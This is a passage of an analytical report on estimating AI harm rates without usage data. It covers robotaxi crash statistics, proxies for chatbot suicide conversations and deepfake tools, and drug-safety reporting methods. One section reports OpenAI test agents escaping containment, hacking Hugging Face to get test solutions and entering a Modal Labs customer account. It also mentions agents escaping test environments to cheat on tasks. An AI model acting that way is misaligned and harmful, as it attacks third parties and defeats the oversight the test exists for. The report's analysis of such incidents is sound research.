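Abraham and colleagues also used fixed rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for AIID and for the DMV. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce a match in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

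kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) ÷ (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The phase indicated by AIID's incidents was therefore almost no help in guessing the phase indicated by the DMV's collisions.

This is partly because AIID recorded so few incidents. It had none in 46 of the months, while the DMV had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could not match in more than half of the period. Even perfect agreement in the remaining months would have produced a kappa of only about 0.4. If California had about ten collisions a month, give or take five, and AIID picked up one in fifteen at random, chance would also have limited the correlation to about 0.4. The actual kappa and correlation were both well below these limits.

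The two records also cover different things. The 75 incidents include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and one involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. Some happened outside California. A sample limited to driverless-car collisions in the state might have followed the DMV's count more closely.

Cruise provides the clearest sign that the reporting probability was unstable. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company suspended its service. Cruise had six to eight collisions a month in the DMV record before the suspension and almost none after it. AIID's count of autonomous-vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of press coverage. It was small enough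 to be chance, but an analyst using AIID alone would have seen no sign that one of California's main robotaxi fleets had stopped operating.

### Whether incidents per mile fell

Abraham and colleagues then divided AIID's incidents by the miles companies reported to the DMV. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat over this period, while the rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than growing risk.

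The decline is too uncertain to support that reading. Its p-value is 0.274, so if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The estimated fall is large, about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years, but the p-value implies a margin of error that includes a rise of about 0.9. The raw count was also flat, so there was no increase that growing deployment could explain.

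The choice of miles is a more serious problem. Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders* gives the DMV's total for the last of the four years as 4,498,066 miles, less than half of the previous year's. The drop made driverless cars appear to be in decline, but the total can have included very few of the miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. According to Teoh and colleagues, those cars covered 13.5 million miles in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles in 2024, while all companies together reported only 552,895 test miles without a safety driver.

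Adding the missing miles would lower the rate most in the final year, so the true decline may have been steeper than Abraham and colleagues found. But the incidents they counted don't match California's miles, with or without Waymo's. They acknowledge that some happened outside California. Others involved Teslas under human supervision, and the DMV's mileage reports leave out that kind of driving.

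Another result in the same paper supports its conclusion better. In one of its models, AIID's count grows by about 44% every three years over the full 128 months, or roughly three and a half times in all. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment grew about a hundredfold in that time, so recorded incidents per mile must have fallen sharply. Whether harm per mile fell as much depends on whether newspapers were as ready to cover a minor robotaxi crash in 2025 as in 2015.

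### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and lists the federal crash reports it counts, so outsiders can redo its comparison with human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for the human drivers. The figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

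The table gives the number of vehicles in injury crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its advantage looks greatest in San Francisco mainly because people crash so often there. If Waymo had used Phoenix's human drivers as the benchmark everywhere, its overall reduction would have been 66%.

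For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies about three crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers. A count as small as Waymo's could easily have been one or eight by chance, but either would still be far below 58.

A count alone would have given a very different impression. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024 and roughly 220 million in the next 18 months. At a constant crash rate, injury crashes per year would have nearly quadrupled.

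### What the comparison needs besides miles

Knowing Waymo's miles lets us calculate its crash rate, but judging whether that rate is good also requires a human crash rate calculated in the same way. Several choices in calculating the human rate can change the answer.

#### The same kind of crash

Companies had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would not report. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. But statistics on human drivers' crashes come mostly from police reports.

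Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, dealt with this by reading the descriptions of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that only 22% would have been reported, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they had about 1.3 such crashes per million miles. That was 68% below the human rate, which must therefore have been about 4 per million.

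Between 17% and 19% of the crashes of cars with no human operator, all of them Waymo's, passed this filter. Counting every reported crash would have given Waymo a rate of about 7 per million miles and reversed the result, making its cars seem to crash far more often than people do.

#### Crashes that people don't report

NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of injury crashes to include the unreported 32%. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

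Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate it uses for its correction may not fit each city. But it also finds a reduction, of 82%, in crashes in which an airbag went off, and it makes no such correction for those. The result for injuries therefore doesn't seem to come from the correction.

The defibrillator comparison lacked this kind of adjustment. The adjustment is possible for cars because surveys and insurance records give an independent estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

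#### The same unit

A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, while official summaries often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles in such crashes per million miles. Compared with the lower figure, a robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem almost 80% worse.

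Matching the unit also means leaving out some events. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two other cars collide without touching it, the federal order may require a report. Waymo excludes such cases from its comparison because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact. This makes the two rates comparable, but neither counts a vehicle that helped cause a crash without touching another.

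#### Similar roads and drivers

Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same areas as its own cars and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Crashes are also more common late at night, but the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day because the figures for human miles are yearly averages. The results provide little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in all five cities.

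The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its cars' effect on current road safety, and that no one publishes mileage for sober drivers or taxi drivers. Comparisons with those groups therefore lack a denominator for the human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, sets out the method and applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that Waymo uses only pre-mapped urban roads, so whatever the method, the rates can't be extended to country lanes or unfamiliar towns.

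### What an independent study found

The IIHS study is a useful check because its researchers chose the crashes and built the human benchmark themselves. They found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although they used an earlier period and a different method.

Their results for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police were less consistent. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven little there by the end of 2024.

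The San Francisco figure looks very different from the 90% reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, but the benchmark probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time.

The study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied both the miles and the crash descriptions. But Waymo's reports to NHTSA are required by law, and the regulator checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies have left out. The filter also depended on the researchers' judgement. At least two of the three had to agree on how to classify each crash, and they discussed any disagreements. They say this method will become unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

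The study could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, but neither had published the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. A company that expects a poor result has little reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's record can't be taken as representative of the rest of the industry.

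In April 2026 the IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly miles by location, and NHTSA declined the following month. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it isn't currently designed to support comparisons between technologies. Requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company. The FDA's advice on MAUDE similarly distinguishes spotting a problem from measuring how common it is.

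NHTSA still plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. An earlier outline, quoted in Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, said the agency would consider requiring companies to report their fleet sizes and miles driven.

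## Can published figures stand in for exposure to chatbots and deepfakes?

Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive, but chatbot companies rarely publish how many conversations users have on a given subject, and no one knows how many fake videos people make. To calculate a harm rate for these systems, researchers need a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the missing one. For example, they can use user totals as a proxy for conversations and the popularity of a face-swapping program as a proxy for the number of fakes.

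A proxy can show whether a rate is rising even if it is far from the true exposure, as long as the two grow at the same pace. If they don't, the difference distorts the result:

estimated change in harm rate = true change × (growth in real use ÷ growth in the proxy)

If real use quadruples while the proxy only doubles, a harm rate that hasn't changed will seem to have doubled.

### A method for partial data

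Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst begin with a precise question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. This forces the analyst to decide what counts as a harm and as a chance for it to happen. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Basis of the estimate | Example |
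|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several proxies combined | Census figures and a survey, to estimate how many people encounter voice-clone fraud |
| 3 | Expert judgement | A plausible range from specialists |
| 4 | None, so the analyst abstains | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. If harm grew faster than exposure, the harm rate rose. Together with the direction of exposure, this gives one of four trajectories:

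| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't determine either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable". A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of people harmed grows, because the label describes the rate.

The method works for driverless cars, where the data are good. Federal crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. But it may have fallen partly because in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Even rates based on a tier 1 source can be misleading if the reporting rules change between the two periods.

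### Estimating conversations about suicide

For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues looked at the same harm they had searched for in AIID and AIM: conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. They defined exposure as the number of conversations in which US users seek support on these subjects, and compared 2024 with 2025.

They found no direct measurement, so they started from OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week worldwide.

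The researchers then worked through these steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users at three dates (140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025) and filled in the other months with straight lines.
2. They multiplied by 18%, the estimated share of ChatGPT users who live in the United States.
3. They divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%, to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million US weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
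4. They took 0.15% of these users for each week and added up the weeks, treating each person as one conversation.
5. They multiplied by the share of responses that were "undesired", which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The results were as follows:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
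| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The paper inverts the fraction for the last change, printing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55. It should be 1.7/3, which is about 0.57, or 0.56 using the unrounded figures. Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", although the estimated number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds.

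#### How sure the model is

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

When the calculation is repeated, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. To get these weights, the method subtracts the second figure from the first, divides the difference, about 69%, between mitigating and escalating, and counts everything else as unclassifiable. The weights therefore differ from the share of draws in each category, and the 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score.

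The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. If they overestimated the number of conversations, they overestimated harmful responses by the same proportion, and the rate would not change. Assuming independence therefore overstates the uncertainty in the rate. The share of undesired responses is a larger source of doubt.

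### What the falling rate depends on

Most of the inputs have little effect on the rate. If the true share of users with signs of suicidal planning were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, the conversations and the harmful responses would both double, and the rate would not change. The US share cancels in the same way. The rate for 2024 is 0.60 because the researchers assumed that 60% of responses were undesired in every month of that year.

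The rate for 2025 is an average of the three assumed shares, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. Rebuilding the calculation from the published inputs gives roughly these figures:

| Months of 2025 | Conversations | Assumed undesired share | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August and September | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
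| October to December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

User totals affect the rate only through this weighting. If use had been constant throughout 2025, the rate would have been 0.40 instead of 0.33.

Yearly totals also hide changes within the year. On the same assumptions, harmful responses reached about 620,000 in July 2025 and dropped to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a single period.

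#### Test failures are not failures in ordinary use

The assumed shares come from OpenAI's published results and closely resemble its scores on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of the conversations, and the October version did in 91%. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use.

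Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless applied shares of this size to all conversations about suicide. ABC7 News made a similar mistake when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety document for a later model, refers to the "extremely low prevalence" of undesired responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and for ordinary use it published only relative improvements, not the rate itself. Still, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful responses are probably much too high.

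The trend could still be right. If failures in ordinary use are always, say, a hundredth as common as failures in the test, the two will rise and fall together. OpenAI's other results support part of the assumed decline. OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm in ordinary use fell by 65% as it introduced the October model and other safeguards, which is close to the 60% fall implied by a drop from 20% to 8%.

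The earlier drop, from 60% to 20%, has weaker support. Together, the assumed shares imply that the October model gave 87% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, the older model that Mengesha and colleagues' estimate starts with. Clinicians who graded both models' answers in difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired responses.

If the rate stayed at its 2024 level until September 2025 and then fell by 52%, the average for 2025 would be 19% lower than for 2024, instead of 44%. With the same uncertainty ranges, the weight on mitigating would drop from 58.6% to about 19%, and the weight on unclassifiable would rise to about 72%.

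#### Different tests of the same models

The size of the improvement also depends on which OpenAI test an analyst uses. The company compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 again in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and in the GPT-5.1 document. The table gives the share of test conversations each version failed.

| Test | August version | October version | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
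| Desired behaviour in conversations about suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | −61% |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm intent, GPT-5 addendum | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm intent, GPT-5.1 addendum | 10.7% | 10.7% | None |
| Unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-5.1 addendum | 14.2% | 5.7% | −60% |

The first test has a stricter standard, since an answer can fall short of what OpenAI wants without breaking its rules. But the second and third tests use the same category name and cover the same two models, yet failures nearly halve in one and don't change in the other.

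#### One company's results for every chatbot

The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's competitors improved as much as OpenAI did, and those competitors accounted for more than a third of the estimated use by late 2025. If their chatbots had started at the same 60% and never improved, the average rate for 2025 would be about 0.42.

The average rate across all chatbots could also fall while the rate for the people most at risk rose. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the widely reported suicide cases involve teenagers. Character platforms, where users talk to invented personalities, are popular with that age group and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, but its users are a small share of a total made up mostly of ChatGPT users.

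#### What the incident counts add

AIID's entries had almost no effect on the result. Mengesha and colleagues use recorded harms as a floor for their estimate, and for 2025 that floor was at most 110,025, less than 3% of the estimated 4 million.

They describe the recorded harms as consistent with the upward trend in their estimate, but the harms support it only weakly. Under their procedure, an analyst needs at least three matching entries in each period to report a trend from a database, and AIID had only two for 2024. Nearly all the harms for 2025 come from two entries, and one of these is a statement by OpenAI about its users, so it is not independent of the company's figures.

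### More recent data from AI companies

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every week from January 2024 to December 2025, although the company published it only in October 2025, and as an initial estimate. OpenAI warned that the figure could change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. Such conversations are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms matters. If the software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be errors. It would also miss some people who never state their intentions explicitly.

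OpenAI has kept changing how it detects and tests for these conversations. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations, and in May 2026 the company described changes to help ChatGPT recognise harmful intent that is apparent only across several conversations. If OpenAI also used better detection to count such conversations, the share would rise even if users behaved as before.

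The company has also begun publishing quarterly data on ChatGPT use in a series called OpenAI Signals. In October 2026 it published its first report on teenagers. They used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting. These figures could help an analyst estimate how many hours teenagers spend on ChatGPT, but not how many of those hours involve conversations about self-harm.

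Outside tests help check what companies publish. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections worked, while others failed or got worse. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alert to the parent. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that published the results, said some accounts had been linked for long enough. Such tests can reveal a faulty safeguard, but because testers choose their own prompts, the results can't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

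Companies may not get a full count from their own logs either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Outsiders have even less data on other companies. As of May 2026, Google had not released a figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

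### GitHub stars as a proxy for deepfake tools

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. Because no company records how often people make them with open-source software, Abraham and colleagues looked for a proxy on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show they like it.

The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, including FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab. To account for old tools falling out of use, they halved each star's weight every two years, so a star from March 2022 counted as half a star by March 2024.

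Abraham and colleagues then built a statistical model of the 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. It predicts the number of incidents each month from the star index, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time. The searches stand in for publicity, which could prompt more reports. They call the gap between recorded and predicted incidents "excess risk".

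This measure was mostly low for five years, rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023. The researchers concluded that deepfake incidents had become endemic, meaning they persist at a raised level. Changing how quickly the stars' weights fell didn't alter this conclusion.

"Excess risk", however, measures how far a month departs from the fitted trend, not how much harm each use of a deepfake tool causes, because the curve over time absorbs some of the growth in incidents. The label for the latest period is also uncertain. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic unmitigated" because they had no evidence that any outside intervention had reduced the risk, but under the six-phase rules they used for driverless cars, it would be "endemic and mitigated".

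#### What the stars can and can't measure

The proxy's weakness is clearest in the most recent data. When Abraham and colleagues divided the timeline more finely, they found 13.2 incidents a month from February to September 2025, the most of any period. Yet excess risk was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown substantially. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or stars had merely grown faster than incidents.

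Because each star has a date, stars can show roughly when open-source tools became popular. They are therefore a reasonable guide to how easily a person with some technical skill could find such a tool. Abraham and colleagues describe their results as changes in reports relative to the availability of tools, not as exposure-adjusted risk.

But a star doesn't record use of the software. Someone can star a project and never run it, and a scammer can make thousands of fakes without a GitHub account. Star counts also leave out commercial apps and websites. The four projects the paper names are all face-swapping programs, so their stars may be a poor guide to the use of cloned voices.

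If people move from open-source programs to commercial apps, star counts may level off while real use keeps growing, and deepfakes will seem to be getting more harmful per use. If a project becomes popular with programmers who never make a deepfake, deepfakes will seem to be getting safer. Testing different rates of decay can't reveal either error, because every version of the index uses the same star counts.

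### Why deepfake scams have no trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether Americans who encounter deepfake investment scams are becoming more likely to lose money. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion.

These complaints cover all investment fraud. In 2025 about 4,400 of them mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, but the FBI's report for 2024 had no comparable section on AI. Victims may not realise that a scammer used AI. Many also don't report the fraud: older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 would correct for this underreporting only if victims of deepfake scams complain as often as other fraud victims did when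 those surveys were done.

The denominator, the number of scam attempts, is even less certain. Two of the available substitutes lead to opposite conclusions:

| Proxy for exposure | Growth in the proxy, 2024 to 2025 | Change in harm rate if harm grew by half |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use the internet (about 249 million) | About none | Up 50% |
| Deepfake fraud attempts detected at call centres | 14-fold | Down 89% |

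The number of people online is a poor stand-in for exposure because it doesn't reflect how often scammers contact them. Fraud attempts at call centres are also a poor match because they are often aimed at companies, not investors. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure is growing faster than harm, which would make the trajectory "mitigating", but they don't classify it that way because they can't support this with numbers.

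### Why cyberattacks and wrongful arrests have none either

For cyberattacks that use AI against large financial firms, it is unclear even whether harm rose or fell. The telecoms company Verizon counted 117 confirmed data breaches at large financial firms in the first year studied and 50 in the second, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, and most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size.

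About 96% of the incidents recorded at large firms in the second year were successful breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. Firms tend to handle failed attacks internally, so those attacks never enter the data, and dividing breaches by recorded incidents mainly measures which cases firms report. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, but that figure counts possible targets, and one firm may face thousands of attacks in a year.

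The researchers also can't tell from their data which attacks used AI. They assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now do. If so, a rising number of AI-enabled attacks may partly reflect criminals adopting AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

Exposure figures are also missing outside crime. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition too. No one systematically collects the number of searches by state and local police, so the researchers estimated the share of jurisdictions that use the technology. A survey of 268 cities found that 20% used it in 2020, and extending the trend gave 27% for 2024, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. Each city counts once in that figure, however many searches its police run.

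## What can incident counts show without usage data?

No one knows how many facial recognition searches police run, but the known wrongful arrests can still be useful. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union tally of more than a dozen. That may be enough for a city council deciding whether officers should need other evidence before they arrest someone. The council needs to know that the mistake happens and how, and the case files show both.

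### What a bare count establishes

One true entry proves that a kind of harm can happen, but having no entries proves much less. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues call the earliest of their six phases "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against treating it as evidence that the harm is absent.

The FDA's advice to drug companies, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, accepts that one well-documented report can be a safety signal, meaning a reason to investigate, especially if the event is very rare in people who don't take the drug or returns when the patient takes it again. Engineers can sometimes check similarly whether a chatbot incident happens again by giving the same model the same conversation, if the company has kept both.

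A count also sets a minimum for the total, which Mengesha and colleagues use to rule out lower estimates. This minimum is only as reliable as the entries, so an analyst has to remove duplicates and doubtful cases first. It is most useful when it exceeds the number of harms that would justify acting.

Entries can also show how harm comes about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly could have. It labels each one by type of harm, such as extortion or growing dependence on a chatbot, and by what went wrong in the technology, the organisation, its oversight or the way people used the system. A designer can use such a list of failures without knowing how common each one is. The proportions are less reliable, since 86% of the incidents came from AIM and reflect what the press covered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines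 which groups AIID's incidents harm together, and similarly warns that its figures don't represent AI harms in general.

### When the total matters more than the rate

In January 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Neither government needed to know what share of Grok's images were sexualised. Assuming the number of victims rose in proportion to the number of sexualised images, there would have been 50% more victims if that share had halved while use of Grok tripled.

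Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about their trajectories. In their estimates for chatbots and suicide, the rate of harmful responses fell while the number of them rose. They add that a widespread harm may need more urgent attention than a rare one, even if exposure to the widespread harm is falling while exposure to the rare one grows.

An analyst who knows the probability that an incident is reported can estimate the total number of incidents from an incident count, without usage data. For common harms such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys over incident reports.

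Some decisions that seem to depend only on the total number of incidents also need usage data. Injury crashes involving Waymo's cars will probably increase as the fleet grows, but on the company's figures human drivers would have had more than five times as many over the same distance. A city that wants fewer injuries should look at what Mengesha and colleagues call the net harm, which is the change in all crashes, including those that the robotaxis prevented.

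### One break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to the test's solutions. They also got into a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models five days later.

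AIID has one entry for these events, based on 12 reports. AIM has at least three: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). The difference hardly matters here, because counting one incident or three shouldn't change anyone's view of the danger.

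The break-in showed that AI agents would escape a test and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, which bears on catastrophic risk even though the break-in itself was not a catastrophe. Usage data would have added little. Suppose OpenAI had run 1,000 similar tests (an invented figure). With one escape, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Few people would call the risk acceptable at one end of that range and intolerable at the other without knowing how bad the next escape could be.

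In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the case "a major warning shot". METR, which evaluates AI models, responded by asking companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. An incident rate would not explain what drove the agents' behaviour or how their training produced it, which are the questions METR wants answered, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

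A single case proves only that something can happen. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Finding out whether escapes are becoming more frequent, or whether one company's agents are worse than another's, would require knowing how often each company runs its agents and how closely it monitors them.

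### How drug regulators compare shares of reports

Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects as the FDA has with device reports, and for decades they have used a method that shows more than single cases can but doesn't give true rates. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary study, illustrates the problem with two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 reports of suspected reactions to paracetamol and 10 for meloxicam. Paracetamol is very unlikely to be 73 times as dangerous as meloxicam, but far more people take it.

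Disproportionality analysis avoids the missing denominator by comparing a drug's reports with one another. The analyst asks what share of them describe a particular event, such as liver injury, and whether that share is unusually large compared with other drugs. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The letters stand for numbers of reports, as in this table with invented figures.

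| | Liver injury | All other events | Total | Share with liver injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 200 (c) | 9,800 (d) | 10,000 | 2% |

The PRR is 10% ÷ 2% = 5, so liver injury's share of reports is five times as large for drug X as for other drugs. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common threshold for following up a result: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports of the event, and a chi-square statistic of 4 or more, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Drug X meets this threshold, with a chi-square of about 56.

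If twice as many people took drug X, reports of liver injury and of everything else should both double, so liver injury would still make up 10% of the drug's reports. The same would happen if doctors became twice as willing to report every kind of problem with the drug. The method can therefore be used when the number of users is unknown and when all events are under-reported to the same degree.

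#### What biases the ratio

The PRR does not measure risk. A drug that causes ten times as many side effects of every kind as its competitors would have a PRR of 1 for each kind. The next table starts from the figures above and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Share for drug X | Share for other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 5.0 |
| News stories double the reports of liver injury with drug X | 18.2% | 2% | 9.1 |
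| A new formula halves drug X's other side effects | 18.2% | 2% | 9.1 |
| A scandal over another drug adds 800 reports of liver injury | 10% | 9.3% | 1.1 |

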